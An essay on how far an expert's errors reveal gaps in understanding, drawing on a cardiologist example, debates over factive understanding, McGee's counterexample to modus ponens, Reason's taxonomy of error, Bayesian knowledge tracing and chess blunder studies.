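In *Individual Differences in Reasoning* (2000), Keith Stanovich and Richard West examined whether errors in reasoning experiments are random slips. If everyone had the same sound competence and slips were equally likely for everyone, a person who failed one task would be no more likely than anyone else to fail the next. Stanovich and West gave the same people several tasks, including logical arguments, Wason's cards and problems in statistical reasoning. People who did badly on one tended to do badly on others. People with higher scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test, also tended to do better on the tasks, with correlations mostly between about 0.3 and 0.5. In one of their studies, students who avoided the error in the Linda problem scored on average about 80 points higher on the SAT, out of 1,600, than those who made it.

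Slips that are equally likely for everyone cannot explain these correlations. But some people may be more careless than others, and a careless person would do worse on every task. Testing this explanation requires an estimate of each person's rate of slips. Carelessness cannot explain, however, why well over half of the students chose the wrong statement about Linda. Stanovich and West also consider lasting limits on how much information a person can process, which would produce correlated errors too. Cohen could welcome this suggestion and compare such limits to the limited memory of a reader lost in a nested sentence. The comparison suits some reasoning tasks better than others. Choosing between two short statements about Linda puts little strain on memory, and most people were not persuaded by an argument for the right answer.

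The correlations also bear on Gigerenzer's reply. If it were sensible to take "probable" to mean "plausible", we might expect able students to do so at least as often as others. But able students more often gave the answer that fits the mathematical meaning. Critics of Stanovich and West explain this by saying that students who do well on the SAT are good at working out what the test setter wants. Both sides can therefore accept the correlation and disagree about whether it reflects reasoning or skill at taking tests.

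A later study by Stanovich and West (2008) suggests that the advantage of ability is narrower. When they showed the two statements about Linda to separate groups, so that nobody could compare them, students with high SAT scores did no better than the rest. Tversky and Kahneman had found much the same for statistical training when they divided the statements between groups. A cardiologist may likewise know the conjunction rule but have nothing to remind her to use it when she estimates the chance of one combination of symptoms and has no reason to think about each symptom separately.

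## Understanding that contains false beliefs

A cardiologist who breaks the conjunction rule when she estimates a probability may still know the rule well. But if she believes that a patient with steady blood pressure cannot have ventricular tachycardia, that belief will mislead her even when she is rested and careful. This second error is a failure of understanding, but whether she understands the subject at all depends on how much falsehood an understanding can contain.

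### False beliefs at the edge of a subject

Philosophers call understanding *factive* if it has to consist of truths. Jonathan Kvanvig defends a moderate version of this view in *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003). He allows that someone who understands a subject may have false beliefs about it, as long as they are peripheral. We credit her with understanding because of her true beliefs about the rest, and the false ones are not part of what she understands. On his view, someone with false beliefs at the centre of the subject does not understand it.

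Grimm (2006) argues in *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge?* that understanding is a kind of knowledge. If so, a false belief cannot be part of it, since nobody can know something false. But a person can have false beliefs alongside her knowledge, so this view alone doesn't limit how many an expert may have.

Suppose the cardiologist has just one false belief about her subject, and it concerns bretylium, an old and now rarely used drug for dangerous ventricular rhythms. She thinks the liver breaks it down, but in fact the kidneys remove it unchanged. If she ever gave it to a patient with failing kidneys, she might give far too much. Yet she reads and explains tracings as well as she would without the belief. On Kvanvig's view she understands heart rhythms, and hardly anyone would disagree.

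Suppose her one false belief is about how a heartbeat begins. She thinks the brain sends a signal down a nerve for every beat. Actually, a small group of cells in the right atrium, the sinus node, discharges by itself, and the nerves only speed it up or slow it down. With her belief, she cannot explain why a transplanted heart keeps beating after surgeons have cut its nerves, how a scar in the ventricle can keep a fast rhythm going, or why destroying a tiny patch of heart muscle can stop that rhythm for good. She might still name most tracings correctly, because she has seen thousands and can match a new one to the old ones. But her colleagues also ask her why a tracing looks as it does and what would change it, and she would repeatedly get those questions wrong.

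These two cases suggest that a belief should count as central to someone's grasp of a subject to the extent that her explanations and inferences about other parts of the subject depend on it. Centrality is separate from how much harm the belief can do, so the belief about bretylium can be peripheral even though it could kill somebody.

The belief about stable patients falls in between. It would lead her to misdiagnose a good number of people, but few of her explanations depend on it. She also knows that blood pressure during a fast rhythm depends on how fast the heart beats and how strongly it pumps. That counts against her belief, because a strong heart could keep the pressure up during a moderately fast ventricular rhythm. If a colleague pointed this out, she could correct herself using what she already knew. Kvanvig's distinction does not clearly settle her case, and perhaps it should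 not, since people understand subjects to different degrees.

### Copernicus and the false centre

Elgin (2007) argues in *Understanding and the Facts* that requiring truth for understanding is too restrictive. The requirement conflicts with how people ascribe understanding and with contemporary science, which uses models and idealisations that are, strictly speaking, false. Her historical example is Copernicus, who in 1543 published a theory in which the earth and the other planets travel around the sun on circles or combinations of circles. The orbits are much closer to ellipses, as Johannes Kepler argued in 1609, so a central claim of the theory is false. Yet Copernicus surely understood the planets better than astronomers who thought that everything circled a motionless earth. Elgin concludes that a theory can embody understanding even if one of its central claims is false.

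Someone who uses an idealisation knowing that it is false has not made an error. A physicist who uses the ideal gas law treats molecules as points that do not attract one another, but she knows that they take up space and do attract one another. Cardiologists often treat the heart's electrical activity at a given moment as a single arrow in the middle of the chest, but they know the heart is more complicated than that. Copernicus believed in his circles, so his case does resemble an expert's mistake.

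A defender of Kvanvig can point to what Copernicus explained. Mars usually drifts eastward against the stars, but every two years or so it moves backward for about ten weeks. On Copernicus's theory, this happens when the earth overtakes Mars on a faster, inner orbit. The explanation requires the earth to move around the sun inside the orbit of Mars, which is true, and it works whether the orbits are circles or ellipses. So perhaps Copernicus understood the backward motion through a truth, and the circles were less central to his understanding than they seemed. Nawar (2019), in *Veritism refuted?*, similarly argues that false commitments may not be indispensable to understanding. Ross (2021), in *The Truth About Better Understanding?*, defends a strictly factive theory.

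The danger in this reply is that its defender can decide afterwards that only the beliefs that turned out to be true were central. Copernicus himself cared a great deal about uniform circular motion. Defining a belief's centrality by what depends on it gives some protection, because his calculations of a planet's position on a given night depended on the circles, and on the whole they were not much more accurate than those of the ancient astronomer Ptolemy. It seems fair to say that Copernicus understood why Mars turns back and why Venus never strays far from the sun, but not why a planet moves faster in one part of its orbit than in another.

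Elgin cannot let just any false theory count as understanding. Carter and Gordon object to the idea that some understanding requires no true beliefs, because it cannot explain why people treat the facts as relevant when they disagree about who understands something. If a man talks fluently about quantum mechanics but learned it all from sham books, we have a reason to deny that he understands it. In her book *True Enough* (2017), Elgin does say that understanding must be grounded in fact and respond properly to evidence.

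Because expertise requires responding to evidence, whether the false belief about the brain is compatible with expertise can depend on when someone holds it. For much of the nineteenth century, many physiologists thought that nerve cells started each heartbeat. In the 1880s, Walter Gaskell and others produced strong evidence that heart muscle can beat by itself. A physician who accepted the older theory in 1870 could have been an expert on the pulse, since he had followed the available evidence and nobody else understood the heart much better. A cardiologist who believed it today would be ignoring evidence that every medical student learns.

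### McGee's election

Some principles are so basic that accepting them seems to be part of knowing what the words in them mean. Timothy Williamson argued, in a 2006 paper and in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), that experts can reject even these without losing their understanding. His main real-life example is Vann McGee, a leading logician of conditionals (sentences with "if").

The principle is *modus ponens*, the rule that lets us infer B from "If A, then B" together with A. If it is raining, the match is off; it is raining; so the match is off. McGee (1985), in *A Counterexample to Modus Ponens*, describes a case from the American presidential election of 1980. Polls put the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with John Anderson, the other Republican in the race, a distant third. Anyone who had seen the polls had good reason to believe two things:

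1. If a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.
2. A Republican will win.

It follows by modus ponens that if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will. But nobody who had seen the polls had reason to believe this, because if Reagan somehow lost, the winner would almost certainly be Carter.

Suppose Reagan had an 80 per cent chance of winning, Carter 18 and Anderson 2. The first premise is certain, because only two Republicans are running. The second has a probability of 82 per cent. To assess the conclusion, we consider only the 20 chances in 100 in which Reagan loses. Anderson wins in 2 of those 20, so the conclusion deserves only 10 per cent confidence. Accumulated doubt about the premises doesn't explain this low figure, because we can be 82 per cent confident that both are true.

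In another of McGee's examples, he sees what looks like a large fish struggling in a distant net. He believes that if the creature is a fish, then if it has lungs, it is a lungfish. He also believes that it is a fish. But he does not conclude that if it has lungs, it is a lungfish, because lungfish are rare, and a creature with lungs in that net is more likely to be a porpoise.

A critic might say that these examples concern what it is reasonable to believe, and that modus ponens still never leads from truths to a falsehood. Zucchi, in *Language and logic*, answers this objection by presenting the election in hindsight. Reagan won, so both premises were true, but the conclusion was false, because Carter would have won if Reagan had not. This version is less convincing than it looks, because "if Reagan had not won" and "if Reagan doesn't win" are different conditionals, and the truth of a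 sentence containing one does not settle the truth of a sentence containing the other.

Another response is to read "if" as the *material conditional*, on which "If A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. Since Reagan did win, "If Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will" is then true, and the puzzle disappears. According to *From McGee's puzzle to the Lottery Paradox*, people who have studied the example seem to agree on this, though they still disagree about whether it is a real counterexample. McGee replies that English does not work this way. People who had accepted that Reagan would win would not for that reason think it true that Anderson will win if Reagan doesn't.

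He also has a proof that the trouble goes beyond a few odd examples. People move freely from "If A and B, then C" to "If A, then if B, then C", a step that logicians call *exportation*. McGee shows that if a conditional obeys modus ponens and exportation, together with some weaker conditions, it cannot differ from the material conditional. With A ⊃ B standing for the material conditional, the main steps are:

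1. B follows logically from "(A ⊃ B) and A".
2. So "If (A ⊃ B) and A, then B" is true, because a conditional is true when its second part follows logically from its first.
3. By exportation, "If A ⊃ B, then if A, then B" is also true.
4. By modus ponens, whenever A ⊃ B is true, "If A, then B" is true.

In the other direction, modus ponens ensures that B is true whenever "If A, then B" and A are both true, so "If A, then B" entails A ⊃ B. The two conditionals are therefore equivalent. Anyone who thinks that the English "if" is not the material conditional has to reject part of this argument. McGee rejects unrestricted modus ponens but keeps it for simple conditionals, such as the one about the match, whose parts contain no further "if".

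### What Williamson infers from it

Paul Boghossian argued in *Blind Reasoning* (2003) that nobody can have the concept *if* without accepting modus ponens. He wanted to explain how people can be justified in using a rule they have no argument for. He answered that if accepting the rule is part of having the concept, and nothing is wrong with the concept, then anyone who has the concept is entitled to use the rule.

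Williamson's argument against this is short:

1. McGee understands "if".
2. McGee does not accept modus ponens.
3. So someone can understand "if" without accepting modus ponens.

The McGee example works whether or not McGee is right about modus ponens. *Is anything knowable on the basis of understanding alone?* (2011), a set of lecture notes, reproduces Williamson's explanation. If modus ponens has counterexamples, understanding "if" cannot require people to accept every instance of the rule. If it has none, as Williamson and most philosophers assume, then McGee is a distinguished logician who is mistaken about a basic rule for a word he understands.

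Williamson adds invented experts because one logician and one rule would not show that the same holds for every inference. Peter thinks that "Every F is a G" implies that there are some Fs, and a conspiracy theory has convinced him that there are no foxes, so he rejects the claim that every vixen is a vixen. He may have published articles about the logic of "every", and he insists that he uses the word in its ordinary English sense. Williamson thinks we should believe him and regard him as a competent speaker with some odd views. Williamson explains more generally that understanding a word depends on a person's use of it as a whole, so orthodox use elsewhere can make up for one deviation.

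Wikforss notes in *Are There Understanding-Assent Links?* that this argument does not rely on the distinction between competence and performance. Peter has no disposition to accept the sentence, not even one hidden by a slip, and on Williamson's view he understands it anyway.

But even if understanding "if" doesn't require accepting any particular inference, it may still require accepting some. Someone who rejected every inference with "if" could not make up for it by reasoning normally with the word elsewhere. Wikforss agrees with Williamson that no particular sentence must be accepted, but holds that understanding still depends on a person's beliefs taken together. Williamson says instead that people fail to understand a word when they have too little contact with the practice of using it. Wikforss replies that two people can share a concept without any contact, and that contact is not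 enough unless it already includes understanding one another.

### Boghossian's reply

Boghossian accepts that an expert can reject a principle on theoretical grounds and still understand it. In *Reply to Williamson on Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori* (2020), he says she may still find it *primitively compelling*, meaning that it compels her when she considers it on its own. She would then be like Kant's astronomer, to whom the rising moon still looks larger although he knows it isn't. On Boghossian's view, understanding a principle requires only finding it compelling in this way.

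Boghossian illustrates the point with Vanna, an expert on "and". She comes to doubt that "Mary ate the apple" follows from "Mary ate the apple and the pear", because she thinks that inferences of this form face problems in quantum mechanics. At first she can still see why everyone finds the inference irresistible. Later she can't, and thinks that people draw the conclusion only because society has trained them to. Boghossian doubts that Vanna still has our concept of *and* by then. She may have moved to a related concept, as he thinks Einstein did with "simultaneous". Suggesting this doesn't question her intelligence, since Einstein plainly knew what he was doing.

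Williamson answers that Vanna can still do nearly everything she could before. She remembers how compelling the inference was, expects other people to draw it and can argue with them about it. In *Boghossian on Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori Once Again* (2020), he compares the change in her to a mathematics student gradually losing the temptation to make a certain kind of mistake. Boghossian objects that such descriptions assume what is in dispute, because Vanna could no longer have those thoughts about the inference if she had lost the concept.

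The reply therefore weakens a different premise at each stage. At first Vanna clearly understands "and", but she rejects the inference only in a sense that Boghossian can allow. Later she rejects it in the stronger sense, but it is then doubtful that she still understands "and". Boghossian also doubts that anyone can describe a child who learns "and" for the first time, clearly masters it and never finds the inference about Mary at all plausible. He argues that this should be possible if expertise is not distracting us.

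McGee himself fits neither stage well. People can balk at the conclusion about Anderson without having a theory. Lo Guercio and Rubin (2024) describe the ordinary reaction as accepting the premises and then feeling puzzled by the conclusion. So this instance of modus ponens is not primitively compelling even to many people who have never doubted the rule. Boghossian could say that only the simple instances have to be compelling, and McGee accepts those. But this also limits McGee's usefulness to Williamson, since his deviation is real but small. To show that someone could understand "if" and reject the simple instances too, Williamson needs invented experts, and Boghossian's doubts affect those cases most.

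Williamson and Boghossian agree on the point that matters for expert error, which is that someone can understand a principle thoroughly and still conclude, after careful thought, that it is false. They disagree about whether she must still feel inclined to accept it.

### Arthritis in the thigh

Tyler Burge's *Individualism and the Mental* (1979) describes a man who has had arthritis for years. He knows that it stiffens the joints, that his wrists hurt more than his ankles, and that arthritis is better than liver cancer. When he tells his doctor that the arthritis has spread to his thigh, the doctor explains that this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man gives up his belief and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

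Burge holds that the man had the concept of arthritis all along. Otherwise his belief about his thigh would not have been a false belief about arthritis, and the doctor could not have corrected it. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same aches and history, in a community whose doctors also use "arthritis" for certain ailments of the thigh. There he would have been right, but about a different condition. What the man believes therefore depends partly on how the people around him use the word.

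According to Wikforss, Burge regards the patient's understanding of the word "arthritis" as incomplete. She is sceptical, because it is hard to say what full understanding of a word requires beyond meaning the right thing by it. It is easier to say what understanding joint disease requires beyond having the concept of arthritis. A rheumatologist can explain why joints become inflamed, tell one kind of arthritis from another and predict which treatment will help. The patient can do almost none of this. He can have beliefs about arthritis because he means by the word whatever doctors mean, and he relies on them to know what that is. A rheumatologist cannot acquire her expertise by deferring in this way, because other people come to her for the answers.

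Williamson (2009) similarly says in *Summary of "The Philosophy of Philosophy"* that competence with words and concepts enables us to ask philosophical questions but does not guide us to the answers. The patient, for example, asked his doctor a good question. People can even define a concept correctly and then misapply it, as language models sometimes do.

The distinction also affects how much we can conclude from Paolo Casalegno's example of Mary. A disability prevents Mary from making any inferences, but she can look at a scene and correctly report that the box is red and the book is blue. Casalegno thinks she knows what "and" means. Boghossian replies that she may have the concept but lacks an expert's full mastery of it. If he is right, an argument that someone has a concept despite an error does not establish that she has expertise despite it. McGee's case supports the stronger claim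 because he does much more with "if" than use it in conversation. Likewise, if a rheumatologist reported finding arthritis in a thigh, her colleagues would probably ask for her reasons before correcting her vocabulary.

### Having an error and lacking the understanding

One way to tell an error within someone's understanding from a lack of understanding is to imagine what she could do if the false belief were corrected. The cardiologist who was wrong about bretylium would give the right dose, and nothing else would need to change. The one who was wrong about stable patients would start to recognise ventricular tachycardia in them, because she already knew the other signs. Both cardiologists otherwise understood enough to use the correction, so their errors were within their understanding.

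The cardiologist who believed that the brain starts every beat would gain much less from being corrected. She could repeat a true sentence about the sinus node, but she would have to rebuild most of her explanations before she could answer her colleagues' questions. She lacked the understanding, even if she read most tracings correctly. Copernicus is closer to the other two. If someone had shown him the ellipses, he could have kept his explanation of why Mars appears to turn back and improved his predictions. And if modus ponens turns out to have no exceptions, McGee will have a puzzle to solve about compound conditionals, but nearly everything else he knows about "if" will be unaffected.

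Burge's patient shows that people without expert understanding can also make errors that are easy to correct. He accepts the correction at once but still knows very little about joint disease, so his false belief was not what kept him from being an expert.

Peripheral false beliefs can also add up to a poor understanding. If a cardiologist were mistaken about twenty rarely used drugs, correcting any one mistake might change very little. But with all twenty, she would have a poor understanding of the drug treatment of abnormal heart rhythms, although she might still understand the rhythms themselves.

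## What one error shows about what the expert knows

To decide whether a cardiologist's error came from a flaw in her understanding, her colleagues need to know which of her beliefs, if any, led to it. They usually don't know this, and have to judge from the wrong reading, her earlier record, and what she says or does when they ask her about it.

### Slips, lapses and mistakes

The psychologist James Reason classified errors by where they arise between a person's intention and the result. The University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* quotes his 1990 definitions. An error is a planned series of mental or physical activities that fails, for reasons other than chance, to achieve what the person intended. *Slips* and *lapses* are failures to carry out a plan or to remember it. A *mistake* is a failure in the judgement or inference that produced the plan. A person can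 make both kinds of error in one task, for example by choosing the wrong drug and then accidentally writing down the wrong dose.

Reason gives medical examples in a later chapter, *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*. A physician who prescribes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 makes a slip, and a nurse who gives a dose late has a lapse. A physician who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for a patient with kidney disease makes a *rule-based* mistake. A junior doctor who leaves the dose unchanged because he doesn't know that kidney disease matters makes a *knowledge-based* one. Frost uses "mistake" differently. The baseball player who drops an easy ball makes a mistake in Frost's sense, but Reason would call it a fumble, since her plan was fine.

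The cardiologist gave verapamil because it suited the diagnosis she had reached. She did what she planned, but the plan was wrong, so in Reason's terms her error was a mistake rather than a slip, and probably a rule-based one. This does not yet show a failure of understanding. If she believes that stable patients cannot have ventricular tachycardia, she applied a bad rule, like the technician before the Clapham rail disaster who habitually bent old wires back instead of removing them. If she knew the signs but missed one that contradicted her diagnosis, she misapplied a good rule, like a family doctor who overlooks meningitis in a feverish child during a flu epidemic. Or she may have known that she should treat such a rhythm as ventricular until proven otherwise, and failed to do so. Of these, only the false belief would clearly be a gap in her understanding of heart rhythms.

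### What to ask her afterwards

Her colleagues can show her the tracing again. The physician who wrote 5 for 0.5 will probably notice at once, but someone who follows a wrong rule will find her answer as convincing as before. Reason, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, says that mistakes are much harder to detect than slips and can go unnoticed for a long time. But people seldom ask a doctor to look again at a tracing she read correctly, so the request itself is a hint that she made an error. A fairer test would mix the tracing with twenty others a few weeks later. Even then, a correct reading may only show that she has learned the rule since.

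They can also check whether the error recurs, though a recurring error is not always a sign of ignorance. Reason describes a children's game in which the answers to a series of questions are oak, croak, joke, cloak and smoke. The last question is what we call the white of an egg, and nearly everyone answers "yolk", even though they know what a yolk is. When many people make the same error in the same place, something about the place is often the cause. Studies of British trains that passed red signals found that a small number of signals accounted for a very large proportion of the cases, which suggested that those signals were hard to see or badly positioned. So if the cardiologist keeps misreading tracings that other cardiologists read correctly, the explanation is more likely to lie with her.

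The cause of an expert's error may still lie in her habits and not in her beliefs. Reason estimates that about 40 per cent of absent-minded slips happen when a strong habit intrudes. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker under a low railway bridge, and six people died. He normally drove the route in a single-decker, and he told the inquest that it had not been in his mind that he was driving a double-decker. He did not lack any knowledge about buses. Reason regards absent-mindedness as a drawback of being skilled enough to do things automatically. A new driver, who has to think about every turn, would have been less likely to make this particular slip.

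Finally, they can ask her to explain the right answer and to apply the explanation to a tracing she has not seen. Someone who has only memorised the correction will struggle to do this. But the doctoral students who broke the conjunction rule could probably have proved it, so a good explanation shows that she has the knowledge but not that she reliably uses it. Each of these tests makes one explanation of the error more likely without ruling out the others, so it helps to work out how much more likely.

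### The arithmetic of one error

Software for teaching programming offers a simple way to judge what one error shows about a person's knowledge. *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor* (Corbett and Anderson, 1992) describes a tutor that breaks the writing of short computer programs into several hundred rules. As a student works through exercises, the tutor estimates the probability that the student has learned each rule. A student may still slip on a known rule or guess correctly on an unknown one. Tutoring systems still use this method, now called Bayesian knowledge tracing, according to *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* (2026). Newer methods predict students' answers better, but their internal states have no such simple meaning.

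Let P be the probability, before the error, that someone knows a rule. Let s be the chance that a person who knows it slips, and g the chance that a person who does not know it guesses correctly. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that she knows the rule, given that she made an error, is:

P(knows | error) = P·s ÷ (P·s + (1 − P)(1 − g))

Suppose we are 95 per cent sure that a cardiologist knows how to recognise ventricular tachycardia in a stable patient, so P = 0.95. Let s = 0.05 and g = 0.2. Now imagine 10,000 doctors about whom we are equally sure. About 9,500 of them know the rule, and 5 per cent of these, or 475, slip. The other 500 do not know it, and 80 per cent of these, or 400, fail to guess correctly. That makes 875 errors, of which 475 come from doctors who know the rule:

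475 ÷ 875 ≈ 0.54

One error has therefore reduced our confidence from 95 per cent to about 54. If she makes another error independently of the first, we can apply the formula again, starting from 0.54, and our confidence falls to about 7 per cent.

Each error multiplies the odds that she knows the rule by s ÷ (1 − g), here 0.05 ÷ 0.8, or 1/16. Odds of 19 to 1 in her favour become about 1.2 to 1 after one error. If P starts at 0.999, or odds of 999 to 1, one error lowers the odds to about 62 to 1, a probability of 0.98, and three independent errors lower the probability to about 0.2. So when colleagues disagree about what a single misreading shows, they may agree about how likely slips and guesses are but have started with different opinions of her.

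A correct answer multiplies the odds by (1 − s) ÷ g, which is 4.75 with these figures, so two correct readings more than make up for one error. The tutor's calculation also includes the chance that a student learns the rule while practising it, which the formula above leaves out.

The formula implies that an error is stronger evidence of not knowing the rule when it comes from a careful person, because carelessness is a less likely explanation. Suppose the cardiologist slips on only 1 per cent of the tracings she knows how to read. If P is still 0.95, one error lowers it to about 0.19. Her reputation counts in her favour only to the extent that it also gives us reason to start with a higher P.

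### Two errors on the same night

The fall to 7 per cent depended on the errors being independent. Two errors on the same exhausting shift are not independent, because whatever made the first error likely also made the second likely. According to Reason, fatigue is neither necessary nor sufficient for error but increases the chance of it.

Suppose, with exaggerated figures, that the cardiologist is exhausted one night in ten. On those nights she slips on 41 per cent of the tracings she knows how to read, and on other nights on 1 per cent. Her average slip rate is still 5 per cent:

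0.1 × 0.41 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.05

If slips were independent, the chance that she would misread two given tracings in spite of knowing the rule would be 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025. For two tracings on the same night it is much higher:

0.1 × 0.41² + 0.9 × 0.01² ≈ 0.017

If being tired makes no difference to guessing, a doctor who does not know the rule gets both wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. Two errors on one night therefore lower the probability that the doctor knows the rule from 0.95 to about 0.33, not 0.07. If the rota shows that she was exhausted that night, the figure rises to about 0.83.

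Errors can be linked in other ways. The two tracings may have come from the same patient, or the same referring doctor may have failed to mention both patients' heart attacks. A hospital that counts errors without asking what they had in common will be too quick to conclude that a doctor doesn't know something.

### Knowing a rule and knowing a subject

Knowledge tracing assumes that a person either has learned a rule or has not. In the study by Corbett and Anderson, 25 students used a tutoring program to work through the first part of a course in the programming language Lisp. The program represented this material as 35 rules, and its seven sections had 40 required exercises in all. After a student finished the required exercises in a section, the program kept giving more until it estimated a probability of at least 0.95 that the student had learned each rule introduced there. Students needed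 between 1 and 49 extra exercises over the seven sections. Those who needed more tended to do worse in the quiz afterwards (a correlation of −0.44), which should not have happened if all of them had reached the same mastery.

Corbett and Anderson consider several explanations. The quiz used different software, some students may have revised more than others, and the tutor used the same slip and learning rates for everybody. They also suggest that some students had learned the wrong rules. The early exercises use simple lists, and a student can get through them with an everyday idea of a list. That idea no longer works when later exercises put lists inside other lists. Such a student knows something that gives right answers for a while, and describing her as either knowing or not knowing the rule is misleading.

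Experts' knowledge is at least this varied, so how much an error tells us depends on what we take "knows" to cover. Suppose P is the probability that the cardiologist understands heart rhythms as a whole. A doctor with a poor understanding of the subject might still read 90 per cent of ordinary tracings correctly from experience, so g is 0.9. With P = 0.95 and s = 0.05 as before, one error lowers P to about 0.90. The same misreading can therefore be strong evidence that she doesn't know a particular rule but weak evidence that she doesn't understand the subject.

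### An excuse for every error

A loyal colleague who always blames the expert's errors on circumstances is raising s, the slip rate in the formula. With g at 0.2 and s at 0.8, each error multiplies the odds that she knows the rule by 0.8 ÷ 0.8, or 1, so no number of errors would change his opinion of her. With s at 0.9, each error would make him slightly more confident that she knows the rule.

People who build tutoring software face this problem because they usually estimate s and g from pupils' answers, and quite different values may fit the same answers. *KT Learning Lab 1*, a teaching page, compares the limits that researchers have proposed. Joe Beck requires s and g to add up to less than 1, which is exactly the condition for an error to count against knowledge. Ryan Baker, Albert Corbett and Vincent Aleven require each to be below 0.5. Corbett and Anderson set stricter limits, with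 s below 0.1 and g below 0.3, partly because they thought higher values improbable. *StanBKT* (2026), a program for estimating these rates, keeps both between 0 and 0.5, because specifying which values are plausible may not be enough to prevent absurd results.

A fixed limit is a sensible precaution for software, but it is somewhat arbitrary, and the loyal colleague could ask why he should accept it. A better answer is that if the cardiologist slips half the time even when she knows what to look for, she misreads half of those tracings, and her knowledge does a patient little good. On the success view of ability, she may not even be able to read them. A slip rate of 0.5 also doesn't fit her record, since someone who slipped that often would almost certainly make more than 10 errors in 1,000 readings.

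He may then give up the high general rate and look for a special excuse each time, such as that she was tired on Monday or that the telephone rang on Thursday. Some of these excuses will be true, but each has implications for other occasions. If tiredness explains Monday's error, she should generally do worse at the end of long shifts, and the hospital can check whether she does. If she reads just as well on other nights when she is tired, tiredness becomes a poor explanation for Monday's error.

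### Estimating slips from their circumstances

In 2008, Baker, Corbett and Aleven tried to do something similar for pupils. Instead of one slip rate for each skill, they let the rate depend on the circumstances of each answer. The University of Pennsylvania's *Knowledge Inference*, a set of lecture slides, explains the method. The researchers began with old records from a tutoring program and estimated how likely each error was to be a slip, using the pupil's next two answers. To see how this works, take the error that reduced P from 0.95 to 0.54. If the next two answers are right, the probability that the person knew the rule all along rises to about 0.96. If both are wrong, it falls below 0.01. (These figures ignore the chance that she learned the rule in between.)

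The researchers then used these estimates to train a statistical model that predicts slips from what the software had recorded by the time the pupil answered. For example, an error might be more likely to be a slip if the pupil answered very quickly or had just given several correct answers in a row. The model does not need the pupil's later answers, so a tutor can use it while the pupil is still working.

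According to the slides, it predicted pupils' later answers much better than the ordinary method in tutors for middle-school mathematics, algebra and geometry, but much worse in a genetics tutor and in another system, ASSISTments. Baker and colleagues (2010), in *Contextual Slip and Prediction of Student Performance after Use of an Intelligent Tutor*, found that the estimated slips helped predict how pupils did in a later test, even after allowing for the tutor's estimate of what the pupils knew. In other work that the slides report, pupils with more estimated slips were less likely to go to college than others with the same estimated knowledge.

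One interpretation is that the model had measured carelessness, which also affects people's lives outside the tutor. Another, from the slides, is that some of these pupils had shallow knowledge that worked on certain problems and not on others. A pupil like this gets one problem wrong and the next two right, which looks like a slip, but only the first problem required a better understanding. The cardiologist who is wrong about stable patients could show the same pattern if her next two patients were unstable.

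A recent comparison of two ways to identify careless errors supports this caution. *Carelessness Detection using Performance Factor Analysis* (2025) describes a new method that takes account of pupils' knowledge and their behaviour in the software. The researchers applied this method and the 2008 one to middle-school pupils playing a game about decimals, and the two did not pick out the same errors. Pupils with more careless errors by the 2008 method tended to do better in the test afterwards, while those with more by the new method tended to do worse. At least one of the methods must therefore be measuring something other than plain carelessness.

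### Blunders in chess endgames

The pupil with shallow knowledge looks careless because the method takes too little account of how hard each problem is. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) studied difficulty in chess, where it is sometimes possible to know for certain whether a move was an error. Chess programs play better than any human, but in most positions they cannot prove that their preferred move is best. For positions with six or fewer pieces, however, programmers have worked backwards from finished games and recorded in a *tablebase* whether each position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw if both sides play perfectly. The researchers counted a move as a blunder if it made this result worse for the player, for instance by turning a win into a draw.

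They took their positions from about 200 million amateur games on an internet server and about a million tournament games between the world's strongest players. After excluding positions in which the player was already lost, and so could not blunder, they had 24.6 million amateur moves and 880,000 tournament moves. They measured the players' skill by ratings based on past results. The server also recorded how much time each player had left, and when studying time the researchers concentrated on games in which each side had three minutes in total.

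Their simplest measure of difficulty is *blunder potential*, the proportion of legal moves that are blunders. If 18 of a player's 20 legal moves are blunders, the blunder potential is 0.9. To compare difficulty with skill and time, the researchers put together 600,000 amateur moves, half of them blunders, and trained a program to tell which were which. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The program was right 75 per cent of the time using measures of difficulty, 55 per cent using only the two players' ratings, and 53 per cent using only the time left. Adding ratings and time to difficulty brought no improvement.

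Small differences in difficulty could outweigh large differences in skill. Players rated 2700, among the best in the world, blundered more often in positions with a blunder potential of 0.9 than weak amateurs rated 1200 did at 0.3. Anderson and colleagues connect this with the *fundamental attribution error*, the tendency to explain differences in people's performance by their traits and neglect their situations. The cardiologist's colleagues would make this error if they compared her number of misreadings with that of a doctor who sees only routine tracings.

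Over a whole game, a player rated 1800 will still almost always beat one rated 1200, although their ratings are little help in predicting whether a given move will be a blunder. To hold difficulty constant, the researchers looked at 25 positions that had each produced over 500 blunders. They could predict blunders in these positions with 62 per cent accuracy from the player's rating alone, 54 per cent from the time left, and 63 per cent from both. Many moves can therefore be strong evidence about a player even though a single move is weak evidence.

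The chess results suggest that an error in a difficult position often shows as much about a player as an error in an easy one. At every level of blunder potential, the blunder rate fell by about the same proportion as ratings rose. Suppose that weak players blunder in 2 per cent of easy positions and strong players in 1 per cent, while in hard positions the rates are 40 and 20 per cent. A blunder is then twice as likely from a weak player in either kind of position, so it is equally good evidence of weakness in both. A correct move is better evidence of strength in a hard position, where strong players find one 80 per cent of the time and weak players 60 per cent, than in an easy position, where both almost always find one.

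If heart tracings are like this, the cardiologist can ask her colleagues to give her more credit for reading difficult tracings correctly, but she should not ask them to ignore an error because the tracing was difficult. Reason adds that the best people can make the worst errors, partly because they try out new techniques and often supervise others while doing their own work. It is an open question whether difficulty matters as much in medicine as in chess. Anderson and colleagues raise the question but don't answer it. Their players were choosing moves in simplified positions, and many had only seconds to choose.

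Time had a less obvious effect than skill. Amateurs blundered far more often as their clocks ran down to zero, but with more than about ten seconds left, extra time made little difference on average. Players who spent longer on a move were more likely to blunder, even in the same position, presumably because they did not know what to do and so thought for longer. If the same is true of doctors, an error after a long look at a tracing may be more worrying than one after a glance, because haste cannot explain it.

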